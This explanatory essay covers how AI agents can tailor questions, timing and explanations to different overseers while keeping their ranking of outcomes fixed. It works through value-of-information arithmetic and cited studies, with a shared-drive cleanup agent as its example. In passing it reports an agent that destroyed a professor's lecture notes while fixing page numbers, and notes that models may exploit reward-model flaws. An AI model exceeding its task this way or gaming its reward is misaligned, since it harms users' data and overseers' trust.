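# Personalizing how an AI seeks feedback without personalizing what it values

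## How an AI learns what people want by asking them

Many AI systems learn what to do from people who compare outputs, answer questions, correct mistakes or approve actions. An overseer is anyone whose feedback a system uses in this way, which can include an ordinary user. Overseers differ in expertise, patience and how much explanation they want, so a system can reasonably ask each of them for feedback differently. The difficulty is doing this without also changing what the system counts as a good result for each overseer.

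Suppose an AI agent (a system that acts on a computer instead of only producing text) is cleaning up a team's shared drive. It finds an old project folder containing superseded drafts, exports, and some raw survey data that nobody has opened in three years. It can delete the folder or keep it. Two people oversee the agent. Ana knows the files well and hates interruptions. Ben joined recently, can't tell which files matter, and wants reasons before he agrees to anything. The agent keeps a profile of how each of them communicates and how reliable their judgment is. A sensible agent might send Ana one line with a proposed answer, and send Ben a paragraph on what the folder contains and what the team would lose by deleting it.

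So far this is just good manners. The question is whether the agent can treat Ana and Ben differently in this way and still rank "delete" against "keep" by the same standard for both. Suppose that each of them, with full information and time to think, would want the same thing done with the survey data. Then the agent ought to reach the same decision whichever of them is on duty. If it deletes the data on Ana's watch merely because she is an expert, and keeps it on Ben's merely because he is a novice, something other than their preferences has got into the decision. (Ben might really need the files for work that Ana doesn't do. A different decision would then be correct.)

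Mistakes of this kind can do serious damage. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, a November 2026 report from Tom's Hardware, describes an agent that was asked only to fix page numbers but also destroyed a year of lecture notes.

### Reward functions and comparisons

A reward function U assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. If U(keep) is 3 and U(delete) is 2, keeping is better by 1. Only this gap matters when people choose between options, so adding ten to both numbers changes no choice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can therefore reveal differences in reward but never its absolute level. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues add that many different settings of a reward function's parameters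 lead to the same ranking of behavior. They argue that a system should not waste questions on telling such settings apart.

Designers often let the system learn U from people because a rule written by hand can reward the wrong behavior. For example, an agent that maximized "one point for every gigabyte freed" would empty the drive. People are bad at supplying the numbers directly, such as whether the survey data is worth 3 or 4, and they often find it hard to write out an ideal answer. But they can usually choose between two options, so the system typically asks them "A or B?"

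The best-known use of such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. In the usual pipeline, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers first train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's responses. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that scores each response, so that its scores make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model toward responses with higher scores. A penalty keeps it close to where it started, because a model that moves too far may exploit flaws in the reward model.

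### How often people pick what they prefer

To get from choices to scores, the developers need an assumption about how choices arise. People slip, get tired and misread. If Ben picks "delete" once, he may still prefer "keep". The usual assumption is the Boltzmann formula:

P(A over B) = exp(beta U(A)) / (exp(beta U(A)) + exp(beta U(B)))

The left side is the probability that a person picks A when the alternatives are A and B. Beta, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person picks the option they value more. At zero they choose at random; as beta grows they approach always choosing the better option. Let keeping the folder be better by 1 and let beta be 1. The formula then gives e / (e + 1), or about 0.73, so a person who truly prefers to keep the folder will answer "delete" roughly one time in four. Other cases follow in the same way:

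| Beta | Chance of picking the better option, gap of 1 | Chance of picking the better option, gap of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |

Errors are more common when the options are close in value, which fits ordinary experience. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) think this property probably accounts for much of the formula's success. It also means that a less reliable person can be more informative to ask, which surprised at least some people in the field. Suppose Ana has a beta of 3 and Ben has a beta of 0.5. Ana picks the better option almost every time whether the gap in value is 1 or 4, so her answers show which option is better but reveal very little about the size of the gap. Ben's error rate differs a lot between the two gaps, so with enough of his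 answers the agent could estimate the size.

Only the product of beta and the gap enters the formula. Someone who picks "keep" 73% of the time might have a beta of 1 and a gap of 1, or might be half as reliable and care twice as much. Choices alone cannot separate the two, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating beta requires a calibration reward, a case where the true values are already known. Freedman and colleagues can estimate overseers' betas relative to one another without a calibration reward if every overseer answers the same comparison and they all share the same underlying values. Someone might dispute that Ana and Ben do share the same values.

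*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the Boltzmann formula by assuming only that a person's choices are good enough on average, to within some margin of error, and otherwise assuming as little as possible about them (formally, maximizing the entropy of the choice distribution). A smaller margin of error corresponds to a higher beta. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the formula is useful but objects that it isn't the only plausible model of noisy choice. Market researchers, for example, often assume that people maximize a value that itself fluctuates at random. The paper argues that inferring people's values accurately will require richer models of their limits. One simple variant, described in the 2023 survey, assumes that the person follows the formula 90% of the time and otherwise guesses, so the chance of a correct pick never exceeds 95%, however large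 the gap in value.

### One kind of answerer

The formula allows Ana and Ben to have different betas, but most systems give them the same one. The common version of the model sets beta to 1 for everybody, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard practice as using one fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of the feedback. According to Freedman and colleagues, almost all deployed systems assume a single canonical teacher, although the developers of three prominent systems found that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) likewise criticizes most RLHF methods for in effect treating disagreement among annotators as noise around one true answer.

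The assumption that everyone has the same preferences survives partly because modeling people separately requires knowing who gave which answer, and the usual training procedure ignores that information. There is also a statistical reason. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows that when everyone does have the same preferences, a model that ignores identity can reach the same accuracy with fewer examples. But if 51% of an audience prefer one response and 49% prefer another, a system that cannot tell them apart can leave 49% unhappy every time, or alternate and leave everyone unhappy about half the time. Barreto and colleagues write that training on the pooled answers amounts to inventing a single user whose preferences are the population's average.

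There are two ways to drop the assumption. Freedman and colleagues let teachers differ in reliability and in the cost of asking them, but keep one utility function for all. In their simulated tasks, a system that chose which teacher to ask learned that function more accurately than one that got a teacher at random. Barreto and colleagues instead let the reward function vary from person to person. For the cleanup agent, the first approach would mean that Ana and Ben report on the same facts about the files, but one is more reliable than the other. Under the second, the value of the survey data could depend on who is asking. Both approaches work mathematically, and disagreement in the data doesn't by itself settle which is right, because Ben's odd answers may be errors or he may want something else.

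### Belief and objective

A system that learns from people's answers is supposed to change its behavior when it receives them, so it is important to separate what it believes about people's preferences from what it is trying to achieve. Here, "belief" means a set of probabilities over possible reward functions.

Suppose the agent starts with even odds between two possibilities: keeping the survey data is better by 1, or deleting it is better by 1. Ana answers "keep", and the agent's profile of her has beta at 3. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance of Ana's answer under it, and then rescales. The probability that keeping is better rises from 0.50 to 0.95. The same answer from Ben, with beta at 0.5, would raise it only from 0.50 to 0.62. Ben would have to give six independent "keep" answers to move the agent as far as Ana's one answer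 did.

The agent gives the two answers very different weight, but it is still trying to do what is best under the true reward function. It treats Ana's answer as better evidence about what that function is, as it should if the two betas are accurate.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes this arrangement as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward function depends on a fixed parameter, theta, that only the human observes. The robot starts with a prior distribution over theta and learns more from what the human does. Because they share the reward, the robot benefits from learning about theta and the human benefits from teaching the robot, so neither behavior has to be programmed in as a separate goal. The robot's belief about theta can change a great deal during the game without changing the reward function it is trying to maximize.

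Standard RLHF does not cleanly separate the AI's goal from the estimate of what people want. Developers fit one reward model to estimate people's preferences, then train the language model to score well on it. This makes the estimate the target, so any error in the estimate becomes an error in the goal.

### What "values" means for a language model

Anyone building Ana and Ben's agent today would probably use a large language model, which has no explicit reward function when it runs. The reward model was used during training, and when the agent reaches the survey data, no step in the program looks up U(keep) and U(delete). Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to the pipeline above, does not use a separate reward model even during training. Developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, and the reward exists only implicitly, in how much more probable the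 trained model makes a response than the starting model did. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing a reward model with the values of the language model it helped to train.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models allows Claude to adapt its tone and approach to the context, while its character and values "should remain fundamentally stable". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, calls for models that understand human intentions and values well enough to use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update also adds a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people prefer. Keeping values stable and learning people's preferences are compatible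 aims, but combining them can be awkward. A memory that Ana is impatient should affect how the agent asks. It is some evidence about what she wants from the agent, but almost none about whether the survey data is worth keeping.

Researchers study whether a model behaves as its developers intend by asking it the same kind of "A or B?" questions that people are asked. Mazeika and colleagues did this with 23 models and 500 written outcomes, swapping the order of the options to cancel any bias toward the first one. A single utility scale largely accounted for the choices of the largest models. Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) appeared in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the test with seven newer models in four domains, and the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of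 0.944. Yet the same paper reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behavior, so consistent answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of how a model will act as an agent.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tried to get closer to behavior by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. They too found that preferences grow stronger and more coherent as models become more capable. The models also mildly preferred answering questions that seemed to come from a sophisticated asker rather than a naïve one, a smaller result that bears on Ana and Ben. It is about which questions a model would choose to answer, so it doesn't show whether the answers would differ.

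The measured scale of a model's values depends on the task it is doing, which is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to speak of a model's values. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in a neutral setting and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across more than 1.2 million decisions, the broad order of outcomes from different categories stayed the same, but rankings within a category often changed. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. These shifts were far larger than those from rewording the question.

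Saying that a language-model agent has the same values for Ana and Ben has to mean that, over many decisions with the same files and the same evidence about what people want, it chooses alike whichever profile it holds. This is a matter of degree, since its choices vary somewhat even when nothing relevant has changed. Switching from an essay to a video script is enough to change a model's trade-offs, so someone who finds that the agent deletes more in Ana's sessions than in Ben's still has to show that the profile caused the difference.

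## Adapting questions, explanations and timing to each overseer

The cleanup agent can use its profiles of Ana and Ben to decide whether a question is worth an interruption, whom and what to ask, and how much to explain. Adapting any of these decisions to the person is interaction-level adaptation, which changes how the agent finds out what people want but, in principle, not how it ranks outcomes.

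### When a question is worth asking

Suppose that deleting an unwanted folder is worth 10 to the team, deleting a wanted one costs 20, and keeping a folder is worth 0 either way. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the team wants a certain folder gone. If it deletes the folder at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. That beats keeping it, so 4 is the best the agent can do without asking. If it asks first and gets a correct answer, it deletes in the 80% of cases where deletion is right and keeps the folder in the rest, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Asking therefore pays if it costs less than 4. In general:

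value of information = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

The agent should ask when this difference is larger than the loss from interrupting the overseer. Suppose that loss is 5 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Asking Ana would leave 8 − 5 = 3, which is worse than the 4 from deleting at once, so the agent doesn't ask her. Asking Ben would leave 8 − 1 = 7, so it asks him.

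Both calculations use the same values for deleting and keeping. The results still differ, because on Ana's watch the agent deletes every folder of this kind and is wrong about one in five, and Ana might reasonably wonder whether that counts as equal treatment. Her high cost doesn't exempt her from questions altogether, though. It narrows the range of doubt in which the agent will bother her:

| Chance that deletion is wanted | Best value without asking | Value after a correct answer | Value of information | Whom the agent would ask |
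| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 9.4 (delete) | 9.8 | 0.4 | Neither |
| 0.80 | 4 (delete) | 8 | 4 | Ben only |
| 0.70 | 1 (delete) | 7 | 6 | Either |
| 0.40 | 0 (keep) | 4 | 4 | Ben only |
| 0.05 | 0 (keep) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |

The calculation changes if the person's answers are imperfect and are right with probability a, whatever the truth is. With an 80% chance that deletion is wanted, an agent that follows the answer expects 0.8a × 10 − 0.2(1 − a) × 20, or 12a − 4. Subtracting the 4 it expects from deleting without asking gives a value of information of 12a − 8. Someone who is right 90% of the time is therefore worth asking if asking lowers the payoff by less than 2.8. If Ben is right only 75% of the time, his answer adds 1 to the expected payoff, which is exactly what asking him takes away. If he is right 60% of the time, the agent does better to delete regardless of his answer,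 so there is no point in asking him even if asking has no downside. The profile's estimate of reliability matters as much as its estimate of patience, because an agent that misjudges reliability will ask the wrong people.

If asking a question takes no time or effort, the answer can't make the agent worse off on average, because the agent can still do what it would have done without it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove this for cases where the agent correctly predicts how likely each answer is and the question changes only the agent's information. The proof doesn't cover a question that changes what Ben wants.

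### The rule in a working assistant

With two actions and two possibilities the sum takes a minute. A language-model assistant faces an unlimited number of things the user might mean and of questions it might ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system called REVOIR that approximates the rule by having a language model supply the pieces. In their question-answering test it worked like this:

1. The model lists five hypotheses about what the user wants, written in ordinary language, and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
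2. It proposes five candidate questions.
3. For each question it simulates the answer that a user would give under each hypothesis, updates the scores, and estimates how good its response would then be.
4. It subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, and compares the best question with responding immediately.

Each user sets a budget for how many words they are willing to read and to write per message. Words within the budget carry no penalty. Beyond it, the penalty rises to 1 at twice the budget, which equals the score for a perfect answer. The budget is separate from the score for a good answer, so a user can ask for fewer interruptions without changing what the system counts as success.

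When the user's budget was 100 words read and 50 written, a small model running REVOIR asked 1.9 questions per conversation. Raising the budget to 400 and 200 increased this to 5.6 questions, but the correctness of the model's answers rose only from 0.537 to 0.553. An impatient user would therefore have lost very little correctness on this task by choosing the smaller budget.

The second test involved cooking in a simulated household for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, about the same as a system that always asked, and used one-eleventh as many questions.

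Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a version that used a common approach, choosing questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty about the user's intent. This approach doesn't account for whether the answer would improve the response. With the small model, this version asked as many as nine questions per conversation, and its correctness stayed below 0.54. Leaving the decision to the model's own reasoning did not help either. Models set above low reasoning effort asked very few questions, and the researchers think the extra effort went into composing a better answer.

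Mistakes that people can correct cheaply change the sum. When users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR with the largest budget asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6. The cleanup agent could get a similar effect by moving folders to a recycle bin. If a wrong deletion then costs 2 instead of 20, deleting at once is worth 7.6 and an answer adds only 0.4, so the agent would interrupt neither Ana nor Ben and would treat their folders alike. (This works only if somebody notices the missing folder before the bin is emptied.)

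REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and both tests used language models to simulate users. Its performance held up when the simulated users gave dismissive replies, such as "Just go with your best guess", a fifth of the time. When people checked the question-answering simulator, they agreed with its decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

### What an interruption costs

The figures of 5 for Ana and 1 for Ben each combine several things, which *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates in a formal model. The model has different penalties for each period a task stays unfinished, each search the agent makes by itself, notifying the person, and the time the person spends answering. If the agent withdraws a question before the person gets to it, only the notification counts. Ana and Ben plausibly differ on more than one of these. Ana loses a lot when a notification breaks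 her concentration but can answer in seconds, while Ben doesn't mind the notification but may need ten minutes to look through the folder.

Counting questions is a poor measure of this burden. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) adds 1 point of burden for every question, up to 1 more if it is hard to read, and up to 1 more if it was avoidable because the agent could have looked up the answer or already had it. A language model assigns the scores. To check them, the researchers showed people pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When people saw a difference in effort, they picked the higher-scoring conversation as more effort 75% of the time.

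They then limited eight language models to one, two or three questions per customer-service task. This cut the attention cost by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of the task score they earned with unlimited questions. Averaged over the three limits, the task score fell from 49.4 to 44.7 and the attention cost from 29.5 to 13.7, both on 100-point scales. The limit therefore benefits only someone who would give up more than about 0.3 points of task score to reduce the attention cost by one point. Ana and Ben could disagree about whether to make that trade while agreeing completely about what a well-done task looks like.

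In the same tests, a method that is also called a value-of-information gate did badly. It used slightly more attention than unlimited asking (30.7) and earned a lower task score (47.4). Zhang and colleagues' gate compares the estimated information gain about the user's needs with a threshold, so it has the weakness that REVOIR's designers found in their own uncertainty-reducing version. Reviewing each proposed question a second time, with a record of everything the user had already said, helped more. This reduced attention use by another 13%, with a small loss in task score. The record stores the user's own words separately from what the agent finds with its tools, so that the agent won't mistake a fact it looked up for something the user wants.

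It is easy to get a model to ask a busy person fewer questions. *LHAW* (2026) gave an agent the same incomplete tasks with one of three notes in its instructions, saying that the user was waiting to answer, was working on other things but available, or was very busy and "should not be disturbed". The busier the note made the user sound, the more the agent's performance improved per question.

Learning what each person wants over months of use is much harder. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants could learn "interaction preferences", such as how much explanation a person wants and when the assistant may act alone. The study treated these separately from preferences about content. Its four simulated users were based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, with the names removed. Over 99 sessions, they never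 stated a preference and only reacted to what the assistant did. Memory systems that retrieve relevant passages from past conversations chose no better than an assistant with no memory. An assistant that kept notes in files chose better but applied preferences in the wrong contexts, which matters because about a third of the users' preferences differed between work and private life. An agent making the same error might learn not to bother Ana about old drafts and then stop asking her about the survey data.

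### How long a question can wait

Since Ana hates interruptions, the agent might save its questions and send them together at the end of the day. Whether it can wait that long depends on what information it is missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it at fixed points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the agent's work. They ran each task three times per condition and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

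The clearest pattern came from short tool-use tasks:

| When the agent got the information | Missing goal: share solved | Missing input: share solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Nearly everything an agent does depends on its goal, meaning what it is supposed to produce. A missing input, such as which data source to use, affects only some steps, and the agent can sometimes find it by looking around. If the cleanup agent doesn't know whether the team wants to free up space or prepare the drive for an outside auditor, it should ask Ana before touching anything. It can wait a while to ask which of two spreadsheets is current.

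The pattern is weaker elsewhere. In a set of office tasks that the agents mostly failed anyway, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. In programming tasks, goal information still helped considerably at 90% (0.71 solved, against 0.46 without it). The goal column in the table is also based on only 18 combinations of task and model. Asking about the goal early seems sensible for short tasks in which the first steps commit the agent to an approach, but the evidence for a cutoff at exactly 10% is weak.

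On their own, the models in this study did not time their questions well. Each model was tested in 100 office-task sessions. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Choosing whom to ask

The agent can ask someone other than the person on duty. If Ana and Ben have the same values, it could ask Ben about a folder that comes up on Ana's watch, and incur a penalty of 1 instead of 5. Freedman and colleagues formalize this choice as a hidden utility bandit. In machine learning, a bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown rewards. The options are called arms, after the levers on slot machines. Normally the agent observes the reward after each choice, but in a hidden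 utility bandit it has to learn from people how valuable the results are.

The model has a set of items, each with a fixed value that the teachers know and the system does not. Every arm produces these items at random, with frequencies that the system also has to learn. Every teacher has a reliability, beta, and a price. In each round the system does one of two things:

- It pulls an arm, sees which item comes out, and receives the item's value without being told what the value was.
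- It pays a teacher's price, and the teacher compares two items, with errors that follow the Boltzmann formula.

The system tries to collect as much value as it can after subtracting the prices, with later rounds counting somewhat less than earlier ones. Every question uses a round that the system could have spent pulling an arm.

Freedman and colleagues propose solving this with active teacher selection. The system maintains probabilities for the possible values of the items and the possible frequencies of each arm. Before every round, it simulates many possible futures and takes the action with the best average result. A teacher's identity affects the calculation only through the price of asking and the chance of each answer. The items' values are part of a hidden state that no action can change, so the system may question one teacher constantly and another never while pursuing the same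 objective. This makes the model a precise example of adapting the interaction under a fixed objective, although the fixed objective is an assumption that the experiments do not test.

In the main experiment, the system recommended AI conferences to a student who found some types of paper more relevant than others. It could consult three professors, whose judgments ranged from random to almost perfect. The researchers compared active selection with simpler systems that spent the first 50, 100 or 200 rounds recommending conferences and questioning one fixed professor at random, then committed to what they had learned. The simpler systems' fixed schedule stands in for ordinary RLHF. Across 20 versions of the task, both kinds of system usually found the best conference, but active selection collected the most reward and estimated the papers' relevance most accurately. It asked less often at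 the start and kept asking occasionally throughout.

When the same algorithm could decide when to ask but the professor was chosen at random, it recommended all three conferences about equally often and usually failed to identify the best one.

A second experiment replaced the professors with COVID-19 tests in a simulated vaccine trial: a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a laboratory test at $62. Active selection found the best vaccine with few tests. The simpler systems also found it but spent much more on testing. A system that vaccinated at random and never tested anyone didn't learn which vaccine worked, but it earned slightly more reward than active selection because it avoided the testing costs. If learning is expensive enough, a system can earn high reward without learning anything about what people value.

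The same trade-off appears in milder form when every teacher costs more to ask. When Freedman and colleagues raised the cost of asking the professors, the agent using active selection asked less, took longer to find the best conference, and earned slightly less reward. Similarly, if everyone on the team were like Ana, the cleanup agent would understand the team's preferences less well.

These problems are small, with three types of item and three arms. The method keeps explicit probabilities over every possible set of values, so it would need approximations to work with a neural reward model. The system also could not choose the question itself, since the model drew the pair of items to compare at random.

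### Choosing what to ask

A standard way to choose a question is to split the remaining possibilities in half, as in twenty questions. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, pick the pair of responses for which the system predicts that either answer is about equally likely. Either answer makes about half of the possibilities much less plausible. They don't rule any out completely, because a single mistaken answer would otherwise permanently eliminate the user's true preferences. They prove that the estimate converges on those preferences as the user answers more questions.

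Their system's estimate is also called a user profile, but it is a different kind of thing from the agent's profile of Ana or Ben. It is a set of weights that record how much a person cares about qualities such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. The system ranks responses by those weights, so two users with different profiles get different rankings. This objective-level adaptation is the purpose of the method. An engineer who stored these weights and a person's patience in one file called "profile" would make the two easy to confuse.

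Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. A simulated user who knew the full description answered the model's questions but volunteered nothing. The model's reward was the share of missing details it recovered. With one question allowed per missing detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the model could ask no questions, the share was about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guessing.

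In a follow-up with 76 people, who could stop answering whenever they liked, the trained model produced images closer to the target. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per image, against 4.9 for the untrained model, and finished sooner (440 seconds against 534). But the questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, and the whole exchange took 267 words instead of 195. Ana would probably prefer this, because fewer messages would interrupt her work, but it's less clear that Ben would.

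The researchers also trained a version of the model on simulated users who lost patience partway through, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained on patient ones (65.9% of details recovered against 69.1%). If this holds more widely, an agent could use the same ordered list of questions for everyone and adapt only how many it asks. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one task and a crude model of impatience. The real participants also seem to have behaved differently from the simulated ones, and the researchers suspect that people stopped once they felt they had said enough.

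### How much to explain

An explanation takes time to read, so it belongs in the same calculation as the question. Suppose Ben is right 70% of the time when asked about the survey data without any context. By the formula above, his answer is worth 12 × 0.7 − 8 = 0.4, which is less than the penalty of 1 for interrupting him. If a paragraph about the folder's contents raises his accuracy to 90%, his answer is worth 2.8, and asking him is worthwhile even if the extra reading raises the penalty to 2. Ana already knows the files, and raising her accuracy from 97% to 98% adds 0.12, which hardly justifies a paragraph of her time. This supports giving Ben the reasons and Ana one line.

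Experimental support for treating Ana and Ben differently is weaker than one might expect. Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026), in *I don't know anything about laptops!*, had 251 people use a chatbot for advice on buying a laptop. Each person got one of four styles of advice: bare specifications ("consider 8–16 GB"), specifications with a label such as "entry-level", specifications with a sentence on what the component does, or all of these together. Whatever the style, the recommended specifications depended only on what the person wanted the laptop for. Ana and Ben's agent is likewise supposed to vary its explanations without changing its standards.

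People who rated their own knowledge as low benefited from the explanations. On a five-point scale, their agreement that they had learned something was 2.9 with bare specifications and 4.0 with the full version. Labels alone did not raise this rating, perhaps because "mid-range" means little to someone who doesn't know what the component is for. In free-text answers, 60% of the novices who got bare specifications said they were confused by the terms or wanted them explained, compared with 34% of those who got the full version.

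Schott and colleagues had expected experts to prefer bare specifications, because earlier work on learning suggests that redundant guidance can hinder experts. They found no significant difference between the styles for experts on any measure. If anything, experts' average ratings for the amount of information were highest for the full version (4.0, against 3.3 for bare specifications). They concluded that designers should give everyone the same full version, including the explanations.

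With about 30 experts per style, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. It also measured whether people felt they had learned something, whereas the calculation for Ben depends on whether an explanation makes his answers more accurate. Still, a short explanation apparently doesn't annoy experts much, and an agent that sent Ana and Ben the same one would have one less difference in treatment to justify. But the laptop advice added only a sentence or so per component, and its readers were paid to spend a few minutes on a single study, while Ana would get such messages every week.

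## What it means for the system's values to stay the same

An agent that sends Ana one line and Ben a paragraph may still have the same values with both of them. But "the same values" can mean at least three things, which lead to different decisions when Ana and Ben disagree.

### Three readings of "the same values"

Suppose Ana, with full information and time to think, wants the old survey data deleted, and Ben, equally well informed, wants to keep it.

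On one reading, the system's values stay the same if it ranks outcomes the same way for everyone. The team is either better off with the survey data or it isn't, and the agent makes the same decision whoever is on duty. It treats Ana's and Ben's answers as evidence about a single reward function, U(outcome).

Keeping the system's values the same could also mean that it follows the same rule for everyone, such as "do what this overseer wants". What the rule requires depends on the person, so the agent deletes the data when Ana oversees it and keeps the data when Ben does. The reward function becomes U(outcome, person), with the person as an extra input. This works badly on a shared drive, because if Ana is on duty on Monday, the data Ben wants to keep will already be gone on Tuesday.

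The loosest reading is shared limits, where everyone gets the same prohibitions and the agent may vary its behavior freely within them. If the only limit is that deleted files must stay recoverable for 30 days, the agent may delete the data for Ana and keep it for Ben, or do the reverse.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI declines to give its models a shared ranking of values for society as a whole. OpenAI's own goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of its published rules and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. It argues that if it trained a model to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be in the position of judging morality for everyone. Ana and Ben's team has an easier problem, since its members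 only have to agree about their own files.

The shared rule is ambiguous about whom the system serves. This is clear in the case of corrigibility, which means not resisting when people correct, change or shut down the system. Suppose an engineer trains an assistant that thousands of customers will use. If she trains it to be corrigible to her, it defers to her and helps customers only because she wants it to. If she trains it to be corrigible to whoever is asking, it has to be given that person's identity as an input. She could also train it to answer the question "what should the agent do to be corrigible to the customer it is working for now?" She would judge the answers, and the question would stay the same when the customer changed.

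Customers still depend on the engineer under this arrangement. If her motives are bad, the assistant will learn a bad idea of how to serve customers and apply it to all of them. The assistant's deference to customers also needs limits that are the same for everyone, because no company will let a customer extract the assistant's source code or get its help breaking into a bank.

Whoever configures the cleanup agent has the engineer's role, and the name of the person on duty goes in the slot. What that person wants also belongs in the slot, but the fact that she is an impatient expert does not.

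### An exact test

Let b stand for everything the agent believes about what the relevant people want and about the circumstances, such as who needs which files and what can be restored. Let p stand for the overseer profile. For each action it could take on the drive, the agent computes a score, V(action; b, p). Its values are independent of the profile if, for every b, every pair of actions x and y, and any two profiles p and q:

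V(x; b, p) > V(y; b, p) exactly when V(x; b, q) > V(y; b, q)

If the evidence about preferences and circumstances stays the same, changing only the overseer profile must not change the ranking of actions.

"Actions" here means things done to the files. It excludes questions and explanations because the agent should rank "ask first" differently for Ana and Ben. For the folder that the team probably wanted gone, the agent scored deleting at 4 and keeping at 0 whether Ana or Ben was on watch, and only the score for asking differed.

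The test works for both a shared ranking and a shared rule. Under a shared ranking, b is about what the team wants. Under a shared rule, b is about what the person on duty wants, so the test allows b, and therefore the decision, to change when Ben replaces Ana, but not when "patient novice" replaces "impatient expert" and the person's wishes stay the same. People who disagree about whether values should be personal can therefore use the same test. Shared limits alone are not enough to pass it, since an agent could stay within them and still delete more files for experts than for novices.

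The words "for every b" are needed because an agent's values often show only in doubtful cases. With the earlier values (10 for a right deletion, −20 for a wrong one, 0 for keeping), the agent should delete when the chance that the team wants the folder gone is above two thirds. At exactly two thirds, the expected gain and the expected loss are equal (10 × 2/3 = 20 × 1/3). In general, an agent that starts deleting at a probability t treats a wrong deletion as t / (1 − t) times as bad as a right one is good.

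Now suppose that the agent deletes a folder when the probability that the team doesn't want it is above 0.60 under Ana's profile and above 0.80 under Ben's. The agent is then treating the harm of a wrong deletion as 1.5 times the benefit of a right one under Ana's profile, and as 4 times the benefit under Ben's. A tester who used only clear cases would miss this difference, because under both profiles the agent would delete every folder that the team certainly didn't want and keep every folder that it certainly did. The profiles lead to different decisions only for folders with probabilities between 0.60 and 0.80.

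Keeping the evidence the same is hard because the profile contains the person's error rate, so the same answer can be stronger evidence from one person than from another. Suppose, as before, that one answer raises the agent's confidence from 50% to 95% if it comes from Ana, but only to 62% if it comes from Ben. If Ana says "delete", deleting has an expected value of 8.5, so the agent deletes the folder. If Ben says it, the expected value is −1.4, so the agent keeps the folder. The decisions differ even though the agent valued the folder identically and used the same threshold. A tester who kept only the wording of the answer constant would wrongly report a change of values.

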